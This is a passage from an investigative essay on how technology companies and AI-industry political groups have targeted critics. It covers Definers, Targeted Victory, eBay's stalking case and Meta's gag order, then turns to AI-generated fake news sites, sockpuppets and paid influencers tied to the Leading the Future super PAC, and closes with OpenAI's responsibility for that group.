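The New York Times exposed Definers' work for Facebook on 14 November 2018, and Facebook ended the contract that night. According to Engadget's *NYT* (2018), the Times also described articles on a conservative news site that attacked Google and Apple. Facebook's *New York Times Update* (2018) denied that the company had ever asked Definers to write or pay for articles, or to spread misinformation.

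Facebook had reasonable grounds for the original research, because a wealthy investor who publicly attacks a company might be betting against its shares. Schrage argued that it would be irresponsible not to understand critics' backgrounds and possible conflicts of interest, and Facebook's board made a similar argument in a letter to the president of Soros's Open Society Foundations, according to Fortune (2018).

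However, the story Definers took to reporters was misleading. Facebook was right that a rich man was paying for the campaign, but Definers had pointed reporters towards a different one. Open Society helped fund the Open Markets Institute, a leading member of the coalition, but denied funding the campaign. David Magerman, a former hedge fund executive, told Axios' *Scoop* (2018) that he had given the campaign $425,000 and was, as far as he knew, its only donor in the early stages. He said he was not betting against Facebook's shares.

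The campaign had made this mistake easier to make by keeping its donors private. Sarah Miller, one of its leaders, had explained earlier in 2018 that it did so because Facebook was willing to spend "a ton of money" going after its critics. The Definers episode gave other groups good reason to think this about Facebook too.

Soros was also a particularly bad name to pass around because he is Jewish, and antisemitic conspiracy theories have long cast him as the secret organiser of protests. Gaspard (2018), the president of Open Society, accused Facebook of trying to discredit people for exercising their First Amendment rights in *Facebook's smear campaign against George Soros*, a letter to its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. Sandberg, who is also Jewish, replied to the wider criticism that nobody had intended to play into an antisemitic narrative. That may be true, but Facebook could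 have foreseen how some people would use the story.

Facebook's leaders gave different accounts of what they had known. Mark Zuckerberg said he learned of Definers' tactics from the Times article (Fleishman (2018), in *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network's Opponents*). Sandberg at first did not remember the firm, then acknowledged that she had received a few emails mentioning it and that some of its work had gone into materials for her. It later emerged that she had emailed staff to ask whether Soros had bet against Facebook's shares. Facebook said the research was already under way by then, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sheryl Sandberg asked staff to research George Soros' finances, Facebook says*. Her email shows that she was interested in Soros's motives, but not that she knew what Definers was telling reporters.

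Schrage took responsibility for hiring the firm and said he should have known how far its work had expanded. He was already leaving Facebook, so his departure was not much of a penalty. The company faced no known legal sanction.

### Targeted Victory and TikTok

After the scandal, Facebook's leaders asked Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, to review the company's work with consultants and propose principles for it. But a few years later the company, by then renamed Meta, was paying for a more deceptive campaign against TikTok, which was a business rival and not an advocacy group.

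Meta hired Targeted Victory, one of the largest Republican consulting firms, to campaign against TikTok. The Washington Post obtained internal emails about the campaign, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran its report as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022). Targeted Victory contracted with dozens of public relations firms around the country and helped place opinion articles in local newspapers, especially in important congressional districts. On 12 March 2022 the Denver Post printed a letter that the firm helped arrange, in which a "concerned" "new parent" warned about TikTok and praised Colorado's attorney general for joining an investigation of it. The parent may have been sincere, but readers would probably have judged the letter differently if they had known that Meta's consultants were involved.

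Targeted Victory also pushed local stories about dangerous teenage trends, using a shared document called "Bad TikTok Clips". One of these trends, the "Slap a Teacher" challenge, never existed on TikTok, and the rumour about it had started on Facebook. In another email, a staff member suggested adding the message that attorneys general and members of Congress should not be focusing on the current bills, so the campaign was partly about the regulation of Meta itself.

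Meta confirmed that it had hired the firm, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook resorts to old smear tactics against TikTok*. A spokesman said that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny that matched their success. That justifies criticism of TikTok, some of which was reasonable, but not false rumours or hidden sponsorship. The published emails came from Targeted Victory and do not show whether anyone at Meta approved the rumours. Even so, Meta had good reason to supervise its consultants closely after the Definers affair and a 2011 case in which a public relations firm it had hired tried to plant stories about Google's privacy practices (Fortune, 2022). No legal penalty is known in the TikTok case either.

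### Stalking, donor pressure and a gag order

The worst of these cases involved harassment and little research. In August 2019 members of eBay's security team targeted Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter, EcommerceBytes, had annoyed senior executives. They sent the couple live insects, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask, threatened them online and travelled to their town to put a tracking device on their car. The Steiners noticed the surveillance and called the police. The team then lied to investigators and deleted evidence, according to *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts.

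Courts convicted seven former eBay employees and contractors, and the ringleader, Jim Baugh, received 57 months in prison. The chief executive at the time, Devin Wenig, had told Baugh that he wanted Ina Steiner "taken down". Wenig denied knowing about the scheme, and his lawyers said he had meant only lawful action, according to ASIS International. In 2024 eBay admitted the facts and agreed to pay a $3 million criminal penalty, the legal maximum. Wenig was not among those convicted, but he will pay $2 million of the $48.7 million that the Steiners will receive under a July 2026 settlement of a civil suit. The Steiners remain free to talk about the case (Willingham (2026), in *eBay will pay nearly $50 million*).

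In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets programme at the Washington think tank New America, praised the European Commission for fining Google €2.42 billion. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had together given New America more than $21 million since 1999. By the end of August, New America had parted with Lynn and his team. The New York Times reported that Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased with Lynn's statement. Slaughter blamed Lynn's lack of openness and collegiality, and Google denied any part in the decision. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has produced an instruction from Google to remove the team. Lynn's team became the Open Markets Institute, which helped lead the Freedom from Facebook campaign a year later.

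Meta has used a contract to limit what a former executive can say about it. Sarah Wynn-Williams was a policy director at Facebook until it fired her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement that barred her from disparaging the company and, according to Meta, accepted $780,000 (Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). In March 2025 she published a highly critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and an emergency arbitrator found that Meta would probably win its contract claim. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he ordered her to stop promoting the book and not to disparage Meta, even with comments she believed to be true. Her publisher could still promote the book.

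Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026, and her law firm, Selendy Gay (2026), asked the court to set the order aside as an unlawful restraint on speech. She alleges that Meta's representatives followed her public appearances for more than a year and photographed her, and that the company wants $50,000 for each breach. She also alleges that Meta complained when she sat silently on a festival panel with other critics (Ortutay, 2026, *'Careless People' author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). Meta says that the book is full of false claims and that she is using the lawsuit to sell it. She was still under the order in early December 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*).

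Meta's contract claim against Wynn-Williams is stronger than a claim against an outside critic would be, because she accepted money in return for a promise. But the public loses information when a company buys silence about its conduct. OpenAI faced the same objection over its agreements with departing employees, which it later abandoned.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

| Company | Target | Method | How it became public | Known consequence |
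|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2014 | Journalists | Proposal to research their private lives | A journalist at the dinner | Statement of regret |
| Uber, 2015–16 | A plaintiff and his lawyer | Lies to their contacts, secret recordings | Court proceedings | Court order, payment of legal costs |
| Google, 2017 | A think-tank critic | Alleged donor pressure | The New York Times | None |
| Facebook, 2018 | Soros and an advocacy coalition | Funding research passed to reporters | The New York Times | Facebook ended the contract |
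| eBay, 2019 | Newsletter publishers | Threats and stalking | The victims called police | Convictions, criminal penalty, civil settlement |
| Meta, 2022 | TikTok | Planted letters and rumours | The Washington Post | None |
| Meta, 2025 | A former executive | Arbitration, alleged surveillance | News reports and her lawsuit | Order against her still in force |

Uber and Facebook both hired outside firms to investigate their critics, which made it easier for executives to say, sometimes truthfully, that they had not known the details. But eBay's own security staff carried out the worst campaign, so a company can also lose control of its conduct, or deny knowledge of it, when employees do the work.

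Most of these cases came to light through journalists, courts or police. The table leaves out campaigns that stayed secret and the many companies that checked a few tax filings and stopped, so it can't show how common such conduct is. The cases suggest that the law punishes stalking and fraud much more readily than misleading publicity, even when the publicity reaches far more people.

Unlike the targets of Ergo's investigation, the recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas knew who was asking, could object, and could tell the public. OpenAI's treatment of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was more like Facebook's use of Definers, because OpenAI suggested that the group was connected to a billionaire without publicly proving it. OpenAI's interest in who owned the house where the group's president lived also came close to an inquiry into his private life, although property records are public.

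Uber and eBay do not build frontier AI models, and although Google and Meta do, their conduct in other disputes is only weak evidence of how they treat AI safety groups. No public evidence shows that any frontier AI company has sent investigators to deceive an AI advocacy group's friends or colleagues. The closest known allegation is the New Yorker's report that Musk hired investigators to look into Sam Altman, a rival executive. The planted letters about TikTok more closely resemble tactics used in the AI disputes, where people have attacked critics through anonymous accounts and disguised news sites.

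## Anonymous accounts and disguised news sites aimed at AI critics

Astroturfing is paid or organised advocacy disguised as independent public opinion. It is named after AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because it imitates a grassroots movement. Astroturfing campaigns often use sockpuppets, which are social media accounts run under invented identities to hide who is speaking. A false-flag account is a sockpuppet that poses as a member of the opposing side, usually to make that side look foolish or dangerous.

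Open advertising can be just as one-sided, but viewers know who paid for it and can discount the message. People who fear for their jobs often have good reason to speak anonymously, and the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). An organisation that invents several citizens to agree with it misleads readers about how many people hold its view and who is paying to promote it, whereas an anonymous writer who gives an honest opinion does neither.

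Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, advertised for supporters and then called more than 500,000 of them "grassroots" advocates. The ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Many of the supporters seem to be real people, so this is exaggeration rather than astroturfing in the strict sense, but they may not have known what they were joining. One ad told viewers that "Congress must act now", but the group's template letter asked legislators to clear away "unnecessary regulations". Transformer found similar spin on the other side, where Public First Action campaigned against "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

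Most of what is known about disguised campaigns over AI comes from The Midas Project, its publication Model Republic, and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers. The Midas Project is itself a party to these fights. OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, says an anonymous account later attacked him with AI-generated posts. He has an obvious motive to blame OpenAI for these campaigns. But he publishes much of his evidence, so readers can accept his technical findings and still doubt his conclusions about who paid for the campaigns.

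### Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from Michael Chen, who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who found no trace of such a reporter (*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*). Chen had also written to PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism" (PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*).

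Acutus had launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles without naming an editor or a writer. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human work. Detectors make mistakes, but the website's code supported the result. The code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" could ask. Anyone could also view the site's editing records. They showed that its automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway. In a typical case, someone resolved all the reviewer's objections within 44 seconds and published the article ten seconds later.

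Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly a program too. At least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, believed the site's description of itself. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with a production of "independent journalists".

Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. These criticised Anthropic and the states that were regulating AI, and blamed journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI. One attacked John Sherman, a safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The remark was fair to report, but Acutus also named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and said it had asked each one whether it would keep working with him. The questions looked like requests for comment, but they also put his income at risk. Acutus reported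 that one client had "privately indicated" it no longer worked with him.

Johnston traced the site to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm whose president, Patrick Hynes, is based in New Hampshire. He then followed a chain of business relationships from the firm to Leading the Future.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Novus ran Acutus | Hynes shared its articles, which often matched his clients' interests, and appeared in one as an expert | Inferred |
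| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's own client list | Documented |
| Targeted Victory had ties to Leading the Future | Its chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| A Leading the Future vendor used Acutus | The super PAC's statement | Admitted, with a hedge |
| Leading the Future ordered or approved the articles | None public; it denies knowing about the site | Unproved |
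| OpenAI ordered, funded or knew about the articles | None public | Unproved |

After Johnston's report, the super PAC Leading the Future wrote of Acutus, "It appears that a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge," and said it had ended the vendor's engagement. The statement, quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, confirmed a business link that Johnston had only been able to infer. The super PAC did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used Acutus for.

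The explanation is believable. Acutus also ran articles that favoured drug makers, the cryptocurrency lobby and Republican Senate candidates, so it looks more like a service for many clients than a project of the AI industry. A client may well not know all of its contractors' methods. However, Meta's experience with Targeted Victory was a warning, and Leading the Future had enough money to supervise its contractors.

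Some coverage went further than the evidence. Johnston's subtitle called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", and PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the super PAC. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* described the implications as striking but said the connections were not "a smoking gun".

### A false activist and his opponent

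In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the debate, according to Obsolete. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. "John Doomer" announced that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, it also posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

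If the connection is right, John Doomer was a particularly cynical false-flag account. People associated with Leading the Future had blamed safety advocates' inflammatory language for the violence against Altman, while an account tied to the super PAC's own advocacy arm was producing that kind of language under a safety advocate's name. Nothing public suggests that the attacker saw the posts.

Parody is a legitimate form of anonymous speech, and the account's defenders could call it parody because its name is a joke and the lint is hard to take seriously. Still, a political group that pays for parody can easily say so, and the rifle post would have been reckless even with a label. The link to Build American AI does not show that any donor or AI company ordered the posts or knew about them.

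Johnston separately found sexualised bot accounts boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backed. This is much weaker evidence of a paid campaign by those groups, because anyone can buy bots to promote somebody else's posts.

### Undisclosed payments and a network for hire

The best evidence about influencer payments comes from Lorenz, who reported in WIRED in May 2026 that a campaign for Build American AI had offered her money to post about the dangers of Chinese AI. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The campaign was about China rather than the industry's critics, but viewers who did not know about the payment could not judge the message properly.

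In November, Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, some of which attacked "AI doomers" (*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*). He found the posts through their links, which passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. Several features tied the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose terms provided for paying influencers when readers clicked or signed up. Urban Legend declined to comment.

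Dowdell's evidence identifies the marketing company much better than it identifies the clients. Only one post in the collection was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Many of the other articles accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being "woke", so it is hard to believe either company paid for them. Three of the articles favoured caution about AI.

Johnston had less evidence in February, when conservative influencers posted seven very similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate data centres within 27 hours. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, he suspected the marketing firm Influenceable, because several of the influencers had promoted a film that the firm was known to have campaigned for. He also named the chip maker Nvidia as a likely backer because it sells chips to data centres. But many companies would gain from more data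 centres, and Johnston acknowledged that he had no conclusive proof even of Influenceable's involvement.

The largest network he has reported also took Nvidia's side. It had more than 400 apparent sockpuppets, with invented identities such as a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. From November 2025 they posted thousands of times, mostly against limits on selling AI chips to China, and attacked Anthropic for its views on safety. They replied more than 100 times to one advocate of export controls, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The same accounts promoted one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests the network was for hire. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed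 to find out who was behind them. Nobody has publicly identified the client.

### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew 173 million views within three weeks. A wave of attacks on AI safety groups followed. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) investigates whether the attacks were sincere or coordinated.

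He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has inspired many AI safety donors. Other lines of attack included linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

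Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts tied to the AI industry, political operatives and the White House. The network included Leading the Future, its donor Andreessen Horowitz, and two advocacy groups, Alliance for the Future and Innovation Council Action. He conceded that commentators with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had also posted heavily. A few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, dismissed fears about AI as industry hype. Johnston also accepted that the safety movement's well-funded groups deserve scepticism.

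The study is better evidence of which accounts were loudest than of whether they were organised. Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. A simultaneous rise in attacks does not prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same news. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also just published an essay on slowing AI development, which Johnston thought had probably drawn attention to METR.

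Much of the backlash against effective altruism was open, and people can answer open attacks because they know who made them. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and critics of the administration called its attacks on the movement a distraction from growing public concern about AI (Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, also criticized the movement, over its funding, in a bylined newspaper article.

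Innovation Council Action is harder to link to a particular backer because its donors are unknown. It launched in March 2026 and promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but the money never appeared, and it dissolved its political committee without raising or spending anything. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of its three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by Sacks, the Trump adviser who had attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The third appeared to be a fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. Craft said that it was not a donor or otherwise involved, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

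No frontier AI company is known to fund Innovation Council Action, and in September the group argued against several of these companies' leaders. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed finding ways to pace AI development. Sacks warned that a government-coordinated slowdown would bring "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, and the group repeated his argument. The Midas Project has gathered evidence that paid influencers promoted some of the group's videos. Even if they did, it would be a mistake to attribute the videos to OpenAI or Anthropic.

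### Whether any of it worked

Nobody has published a measurement of how many minds these campaigns changed, but the available signs suggest few. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. One reader commented under the investigation that the site was deceptive but largely inconsequential. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that, as of August, the site had published nothing new since the exposure. However, its operators had set it up so that AI systems could easily read its articles, so some of its claims may have reached people through chatbots' answers, which a count of links would not include.

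The Florida bill passed its first committee by 24 votes to 1 the day after the influencers' last posts. In September, polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public had grown more in one week than in the previous year, despite the backlash. Johnston still thought the attacks on safety groups were working in many ways, citing the White House's participation. That is poor evidence of persuasion, because he also counted the White House among the sources of the attacks.

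Hashim and Irwin reported that Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to the super PAC Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The staff had many reasons to dislike the super PAC, so it is impossible to say how much the fake reporters and accounts contributed to the backlash.

Polls and votes also would not measure the effects on individual critics. Acutus could have harmed John Sherman with very few readers, because a client could have dropped him after a single email. It is uncertain whether one did, since Acutus is the only source for that claim.

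## Whether a company answers for its executives' political groups

The super PAC Leading the Future says it did not know what its vendor was doing with Acutus, and OpenAI says it cannot see what Leading the Future is doing. OpenAI shares the blame for the super PAC's paid influencers and fake accounts if the group is really OpenAI's; otherwise, critics have been blaming the company for other people's conduct.

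Leading the Future launched in August 2025 under two political operatives. Zac Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, the firm Meta had hired to campaign against TikTok. Josh Vlasto had worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and was a spokesman for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, according to Fortune (2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave the group $12.5 million that year, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* found in federal records. Campaign law lets a super PAC take advice or even orders from its donors, so the dispute is mostly about responsibility and candour rather than legality.

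### OpenAI's statement of 1 June 2026

OpenAI wrote in its post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It added that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use "tactics like astroturfing".

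The denial of direction is in the present tense, so it does not cover what OpenAI's people did when the group was starting. The post names the Brockmans but not Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who advised the group's founders. It does mention employees who advise political organisations, and classes that as personal activity too.

### Funding

A company might answer for an outside group if it funded or directed the group, if it knew what the group was doing and kept supporting it, or if it let people believe the group spoke for the company when it could have corrected them. Some critics think it is enough that the company benefits.

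Funding is the easiest ground to test, at least for the super PAC Leading the Future, whose donors are public, unlike those of its nonprofit arm, Build American AI. On 3 May 2026, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the message in June. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that neither the super PAC nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

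Leamer ran the organisation, so his message deserves some weight. But he may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He explained in a later message that Leading the Future funds Build American AI. The Brockmans' money could have reached Leamer's group through the super PAC, and both denials would still be true. That seems more likely than a secret company payment, because OpenAI's denial was specific and a single bank record could disprove it.

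Anthropic is more open to criticism on this point than OpenAI because it donated to Public First Action as a company, so it cannot call that support an executive's private choice.

### Direction

Leamer also told Transformer that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Hunt said those two men alone make the decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, since "a say" might mean anything from an occasional phone call to a veto. Leamer also may not have witnessed the conversations he described, which were between the funders and the people above him.

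Lehane's part in the founding is better documented. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Obsolete, reported that he and Brockman joined early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, took part too. OpenAI accepts that the founders consulted Lehane but says he has no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED that he had given the group no feedback since its launch and had advised Brockman on his political spending only "in a very general way".

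Transformer added that people in AI policy believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead the group. When it asked, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this. This is weak evidence, although the two men had worked together on Fairshake. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the large technology companies, called Leading the Future Lehane's "brainchild". That is hard to accept, because McCune was in the early talks and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders each gave as much as the Brockmans gave together.

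Lehane's role is stronger evidence against OpenAI than Brockman's donation is. Lehane is OpenAI's chief political strategist, and he helped to start a group that would campaign on the company's main product, so it is hard to treat his advice as separate from his job. OpenAI should therefore answer for helping to create Leading the Future. That does not make it responsible for everything Vlasto and Moffatt did afterwards, just as a founder who leaves a charity is not responsible for its later scandals. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, thought that Lehane's early involvement seemed to contradict the June statement. Strictly, it does not, because OpenAI denied only that it was directing the group at the time, but the statement would have misled a reader who knew nothing of Lehane's involvement.

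### Knowledge and benefit

OpenAI's claim to have no view into the group's operations became less useful after reports on Acutus and the influencer campaign appeared in April and May 2026, because OpenAI then knew roughly what everyone else knew.

Learning of a group's conduct makes someone responsible for it mainly if they keep helping the group. The Brockmans gave their $25 million in 2025, before any of these reports, and made no further payment in the first half of 2026. So, on the public record, neither they nor OpenAI paid for the covert tactics after learning of them. It is unknown whether Brockman asked the group to stop them.

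Benefiting from a political group's work is a poor test, by itself, of whether a company answers for that group. OpenAI might well gain from lighter regulation, but so would Google, Meta and dozens of start-ups, and nobody thinks they all answer for Leading the Future. The connection also hurt OpenAI. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, wrote that by the autumn the group was almost poisonous to anyone associated with it.

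### Failure to disown the group

*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Leading the Future claimed at its launch to represent "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". People in Washington seem to have taken this literally. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. He is only one observer, but Leamer's text message suggests that there was confusion inside the group too.

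OpenAI told reporters in May that it was separate from the super PAC Leading the Future. Its June statement was much clearer, and came about nine months after the group's launch. OpenAI condemned astroturfing in general but did not accuse the group of it. Lehane was a little more direct in interviews, telling WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, still read the statement as a criticism of the group's tactics, and was glad that staff could now show it to congressional aides.

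Days after the statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. OpenAI could then have disowned the group much more convincingly by naming this specific case of the conduct it had just condemned.

### How employees put pressure on Brockman

OpenAI's staff did more than any regulator to make the company address the issue. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, an employee told Transformer. Some were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. The company's statement followed in June. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed it for employees the same day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal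 Slack messages.

Ten days later Brockman wrote on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the group kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting its staff. He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million in all. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the public learned of the change only on 30 September, when the New York Times published the message.

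Brockman attributed the decision to the distraction, while the Semafor headline credits the employees. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC with an interest in claiming a victory, credits both the employees and pressure from outside OpenAI. Brockman had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he may simply have come to like the group less. The group's bad reputation could also have mattered. One much-cited sign of it, however, came three months after his message, when about 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders in a letter to refuse the group's money.

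The dates make it less clear that employees pressured Brockman into his decision. Leading the Future had told the Times to expect the second payment in the first quarter of 2026, and that deadline passed before the May meeting. Brockman may already have had doubts, or he may just have been late. Staff pressure is still the best explanation for the June message, since he wrote it to the staff and about them. OpenAI also had a practical reason to listen to its staff. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an investor in the company said that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

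Brockman also wrote that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He may have meant the damage to OpenAI. If he meant the group's behaviour, he thought a donor could change it, which would fit Leamer's account better than Hunt's.

Some employees spent their own money on the other side. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 as a $5 million effort backed by technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000 (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who had publicly welcomed the June statement, gave $5,000. Guardrails Alliance had reported about $742,000 in receipts by the end of June, compared with nearly $76 million for Leading the Future's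 main super PAC.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, told Fearn that the gifts suggested OpenAI's staff felt free to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". That reading is generous to OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took the firings as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance for dissent was limited, but no public evidence connects them with the super PAC.

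### The case for separating OpenAI from the group

Executives have the same political rights as anyone else, and California law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so OpenAI could not simply have ordered Brockman not to donate. He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, which suggests that he has political goals of his own. And if his donations count as OpenAI's, then Cerón Uribe's arguably do too, which would mean the company is funding both sides.

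The group's positions sometimes differed from OpenAI's. "Roon", a well-known pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that Leading the Future and the company's global affairs team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". For example, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, while Build American AI supported it but criticized its requirement for outside audits.

The group's later move towards OpenAI weakens this argument. In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override state AI rules. By June 2026 Leading the Future had endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions against the legislator who sponsored it. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315, so Leading the Future was moving away from its largest donors' position. This could reflect OpenAI's influence or ordinary political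 caution, since both measures had already passed and fighting them offered little gain.

### The case against

Theodore Schleifer, who covers political money for the New York Times, argued that a company whose founder donates in a "personal capacity" can "have it both ways", disowning the gift when it is embarrassing and claiming it when that is convenient. Brockman made this easier in February 2026, when he told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. He is also the company's president, so legislators who deal with OpenAI have reason to care what he thinks of them.

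The strongest case for holding OpenAI responsible is that its president, Brockman, supplied a large share of the money, its chief political strategist, Lehane, helped at the start, and for months the company did little to correct people who naturally concluded that it was behind the effort. That case doesn't depend on a secret payment or a chain of command. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which promotes disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that executives' donations "can pose a serious risk to a company". He thought boards should consider that risk when the donations overlap with the company's regulatory interests. OpenAI's board could have done so without restricting Brockman's rights, for instance by deciding whether Lehane should advise political groups.

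### Records that would settle the dispute

- **Build American AI's donor records** would show whether OpenAI ever paid it, and which four funders Leamer had in mind.
- **Lehane's messages to Vlasto, Moffatt and McCune** would show who chose Vlasto, whether Lehane was working on OpenAI's behalf, and when his involvement ended.
- **The terms that Leading the Future offered its donors**, along with its later correspondence with them, would show what "a say" meant.
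- **Contracts and instructions to vendors** would show who ordered or approved the covert accounts. Such records may be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reported that the group had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

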